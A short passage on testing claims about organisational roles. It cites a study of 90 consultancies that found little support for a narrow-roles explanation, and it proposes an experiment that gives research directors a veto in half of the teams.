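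Claims about roles and institutions can be specific enough to test. Shen and colleagues checked their explanation based on narrow roles against their 90 consultancies and found little support for it. Researchers could also test the effect of a veto by giving it to the research director in half of the teams and comparing the plans that reach the bank.
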